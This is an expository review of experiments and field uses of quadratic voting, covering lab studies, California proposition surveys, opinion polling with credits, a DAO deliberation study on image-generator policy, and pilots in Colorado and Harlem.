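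The experiment can't confirm a square-root rule, because it had only two sizes of stake. Random errors could also flatten the ratio, since a person whose best ballot is one vote has far more room to buy too many votes than too few. Goeree and Zhang reproduce the pattern fairly well with a model in which people make random errors and overestimate their chance of changing the result. In the model, people overestimate the effect of a small purchase more than that of a large one, so those with little at stake buy too many votes. The overestimate would be harmless if it multiplied everyone's chance by the same number.

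Even so, the groups made better decisions than a majority vote would have. The expected inefficiency of quadratic voting was 3.5 percent in groups of three. In groups of eleven, it was 5.5 percent at the higher price and 7.6 percent at the lower price. Majority voting without any mistakes would have been 11 percent inefficient in groups of three and 14 percent in groups of eleven. Votes didn't have to be exactly proportional to stakes to produce this improvement. In a group of three, one person with the average high-stakes ballot of 4.4 votes still defeats two people who cast 1.6 each. If everyone had cast the average ballot for their stake, the inefficiency would have been at most 2 percent in every treatment, so most of the loss came from differences between the ballots of people with the same stake.

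Quadratic voting did worst when the majority had less at stake in total than the minority. This is the problem it is meant to solve, and majority voting always produces the wrong result here. In these cases, the expected inefficiency of quadratic voting was about 23 percent at the higher price and 29 percent at the lower one.

Eighteen of the 20 groups of eleven chose quadratic voting for the second part, but only four of the ten groups of three did. In theory, everyone should gain from the change on average. People with low stakes did gain, partly through the refunds. In groups of eleven, people with high stakes did no better at the lower price than under majority voting, and did worse at the higher price.

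Goeree and Zhang also describe a 2014 classroom experiment by Cárdenas, Mantilla and Zárate, in which students could exchange tickets for votes or keep them for a raffle of a Colombian national soccer team jersey. Like money, unspent tickets were therefore still useful outside the vote. The experiment produced only two independent observations, too few to test whether quadratic voting led to better decisions.

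### A good result for the wrong reasons

In *A Study of Quadratic Voting*, Liang (2021) tested a case where theory predicts that quadratic voting will do badly. Two taxpayers and an official vote on whether to hold an audit, which would cost each of them two points. In some rounds the official can steal, and only the official knows which rounds these are. If there is no audit in those rounds, the official gains six points and each taxpayer loses eight. The taxpayers therefore buy votes without knowing how much an audit is worth to them, and the official has the most reason to block an audit when it would do the most good.

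Liang recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 27 people in nine groups completed all 40 rounds. They could spend up to eight points on votes in each round, and 50 points were worth a dollar. If everyone had voted strategically, the group would have lost an average of 7.3 points per round under quadratic voting and 6 under majority voting. The actual losses were 6.2 points under quadratic voting and 6.3 under majority voting, a difference that was not statistically significant.

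Quadratic voting did better than predicted because people did not follow the strategies theory recommends. In 60 of 200 decisions, officials cast ballots that could only reduce their own earnings in that round. In ten of these they voted for an audit that would stop them from stealing, in 35 they voted for an audit when they had nothing to steal, and in 15 they spent more than two points to avoid losing two to an audit.

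Participants played every round with the same partners and saw the vote totals, so some may have been helping others in the hope of receiving help later. Switching to the predicted strategy would also have earned a participant only about two cents more per round. In a large election, an ordinary voter would usually gain even less by calculating correctly. The experiment casts doubt on whether voters maximize their expected benefit, even though the decisions turned out reasonably well.

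### Four California propositions

The main prediction for a fixed budget is that voters divide their credits so that their votes are proportional to their values. Casella and Sanchez, in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, compared this kind of ballot with *storable votes*, a simpler method that gives each person one regular vote per question and a bonus vote to add to any question. In May 2016, they recruited 647 Californians through Mechanical Turk to vote on four propositions that campaigners were preparing for the November ballot. The propositions concerned bilingual education, immigration checks by the police, teachers' tenure and public votes on large infrastructure projects.

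After excluding unusable responses, Casella and Sanchez had 306 people in the storable-votes group and 313 in the quadratic group. To give participants a reason to vote seriously, they promised $250 to an organization working for any proposition that passed. Each person in the quadratic group chose one of four colors and then cast the votes of that color on different propositions, rather than buying votes one by one.

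| Color | Number of votes | Weight of each vote | Total price if each vote costs the square of its weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Green | 3 | 1.2 | 4.32 |
| Yellow | 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Red | 1 | 2 | 4 |

As the last column shows, the ballot was roughly equivalent to a budget of four credits. But people had to give equal weight to every proposition they voted on. Someone with values of 8 and 6 on two propositions and no interest in the others could cast two yellow votes but could not give the first proposition more weight than the second. This design can show how far people concentrate their votes, but not whether their votes are proportional to their values.

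Forty percent of people put everything on one proposition by choosing the red vote, although only 24 percent should have, given how important they said each proposition was. This may be because they expected some results to be closer than others, since a voter with a fixed budget should favor questions on which a vote is more likely to matter. *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting* (Casella and Sanchez, 2018), an earlier draft of the study, reports a rough check in which participants saw the results of a small earlier poll and could revise their ballots. About 10 percent did, with negligible effect on the totals. The check is weak because the poll's margin of error was so wide that it left every result in doubt.

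### Estimating the gains

Neither method changed the result of any of the four propositions. Under quadratic voting, the immigration measure failed by 124.6 votes to 124.4, compared with 136 to 130 under majority voting. Since each person's votes on the four propositions depend on one another, each group provided only one observation of how its method works. Casella and Sanchez therefore simulated 10,000 elections for each sample by drawing people from it at random, allowing repeats.

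Before the special ballots, participants had divided 100 points among the four propositions according to importance. Casella and Sanchez used these points to measure what each proposition was worth to each person. They added up the points on each side and counted a decision as correct if the side with more points won. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement over deciding by coin toss each method achieved. The next table gives averages for simulations that combine the two samples and use several models of how people vote.

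| | Majority voting | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible improvement over coin tosses | 89% | 94% | 97% |
| Simulations in which a minority won at least once | none | 18% | 34% |
| Of those, simulations with a lower point total than under majority voting | not applicable | 14% | 13% |

Quadratic voting has the highest average, but the differences in the top row are not statistically significant. Its minority victories were also less reliable when the simulations used the ballots people actually cast. In those simulations, it captured 64 percent of the gains that majority voting had missed, but 36 percent of the simulations with a minority victory had a lower point total than majority voting would have produced. Because people chose the red vote so often, Casella and Sanchez suggest adding one regular vote per proposition, which would bring the method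 closer to storable votes.

The points also limit what the comparison can show about welfare, because giving everyone 100 treats them all as having the same total amount at stake. In the earlier example of Kira, Leo and Mona, Kira would give 43 points to the first question and the other two would give it 57 each. Measured in points, the first proposal should fail by 114 to 43, although Kira would gain more from it than the other two would lose. The fixed budget's wrong result would therefore count as correct. Casella and Sanchez chose equal totals to encourage honest answers and to keep differences in scale from distorting the comparison. The study can therefore detect gains from letting people set priorities, but not the loss that occurs when some people have more at stake overall.

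### Credits in opinion surveys

In *Quadratic voting in the wild* (2017), Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues tested credits as a way to measure opinions. In February 2016, they asked registered American voters about ten policy proposals, including a higher minimum wage, a ban on abortion and background checks for gun buyers. In one group, 1,048 people each had 100 credits to spend on whole votes for or against the proposals. A second group of 1,095 used a seven-point Likert scale from "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor". A third group of 1,055 completed both surveys.

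People voting with credits spent an average of 132 seconds on the proposals, compared with 102 seconds for the Likert group, and revised their answers about five times instead of once. They often revised because a vote on one proposal left too few credits for another. Many also tried to use all their credits, as the theory predicts when leftover credits are worthless.

Fewer people than expected cast zero votes on a proposal, and Quarfoot and colleagues suspect that respondents were using up spare credits on issues they had no opinion on. Someone who casts nine votes on one proposal and four on another has spent 97 of 100 credits. Another vote on either would cost at least nine credits, so the last three can buy only single votes on three other proposals. A reader of the ballot can't tell whether the voter had a mild preference on those proposals or just wanted to use up the credits. Quarfoot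 and colleagues suggest allowing fractional votes or letting people save credits.

They also found that answers under quadratic voting clustered near the middle of the scale in a rough bell curve, which they take as a sign of more measured opinions. The budget accounts for at least part of this pattern. With 100 credits for ten proposals, the average of a person's squared votes can't exceed 10, so most votes have to be small on a scale from −10 to +10. The Likert survey had no budget, so respondents could choose the most extreme answer on all ten proposals.

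A question at the end of the survey provides better evidence that the votes carried information. It asked people to tick the issues on which they might want to take action. People who chose the strongest supportive answer on the Likert scale ticked the issue 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 42.8 percent for those who cast at least three votes in favor. Within the second group, however, interest rose with the number of votes, so the votes showed differences between people whom the Likert scale had grouped together.

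This supports the claim that people use votes to express degrees of preference. It doesn't show that six votes reflect twice the value of three, because willingness to tick a box has no known relation to value. Respondents also couldn't affect any decision through the survey, so they had no marginal benefit to compare with the cost of a vote.

Respondents liked the survey with credits slightly less than the Likert survey, rating it 7.9 out of 10 compared with 8.5. Some complained that the rising price kept them from showing how they felt. *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023) compared two ballots for dividing public money, a ranked ballot and a cumulative ballot, on which people divide points among projects at a flat price. Its respondents rated the cumulative ballot 7.63 out of 10 for expressing their preferences and the ranked one 6.06, and 75 percent preferred the cumulative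 ballot. People can therefore value a graded ballot without a quadratic price, so their satisfaction with one is not evidence for charging the square.

### Equal and unequal tokens

In an experiment reported in *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2026) asked 177 people how an AI image generator should handle prompts that invite gender stereotypes, such as "A nurse helping a CEO". One round involved 102 people from countries in the Global South, including India and Nigeria, and the other 75 blind people in the United States. After discussing the issue, participants voted on four options, which included leaving the model as it was and adapting its images to each user's preferences. Some used quadratic voting and others a weighted ranking, and they received either equal numbers of tokens or an unequal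 "20/80" distribution.

The voting method had a statistically significant effect on how people divided their tokens only in the first round, when quadratic voters gave 11 percentage points less to an option that would use more personal information. In tests of each factor separately, whether people received equal or unequal numbers of tokens had no significant effect in either round. In the first round, the average shares quadratic voters gave to the four options add up to only 90 percent with equal tokens and 84 percent with unequal ones. Some people may have left tokens unspent, contrary to the prediction for a fixed budget, but the averages could also include people who didn't vote.

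The clearest effects were on people's opinions of the process. Quadratic voters rated it about 0.4 points fairer than ranked voters did, but gave it lower marks for civil liberties and participatory democracy. People with equal tokens were much less worried that the distribution of voting power would lead to unexpected outcomes. They were also more likely to feel that the voting method meaningfully included their voice if they used quadratic voting.

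These findings support equal budgets as a way to make a vote feel fair. Sharma and colleagues also write that quadratic voting gave marginalized participants more influence than one person, one vote would have, but their experiment had no condition with one vote per person, so it can't support that comparison. They also had no measure, apart from the votes, of what each option was worth to participants, so they couldn't test proportionality or the quality of the decision.

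### Uses in practice

According to Liang, members of the Colorado caucus reported that quadratic voting gave them a clearer signal than the previous year's method. Legislators with a long list of bills may well benefit from seeing which ones their colleagues care about most. The members' report is evidence that they found the totals useful, but not that their votes were proportional to the value they placed on each bill.

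A pilot in Harlem used quadratic voting to choose local spending proposals. *Quadratic Voting in New York City*, an account by RadicalxChange, the foundation that promotes the method, describes online quadratic voting as secure and practical for consulting residents if people can access and understand the ballot. The published results give 136 votes to a $1,000 proposal called The Baxter. That total could come from 136 people casting one vote each or 34 casting four each, and only the individual ballots could show which.
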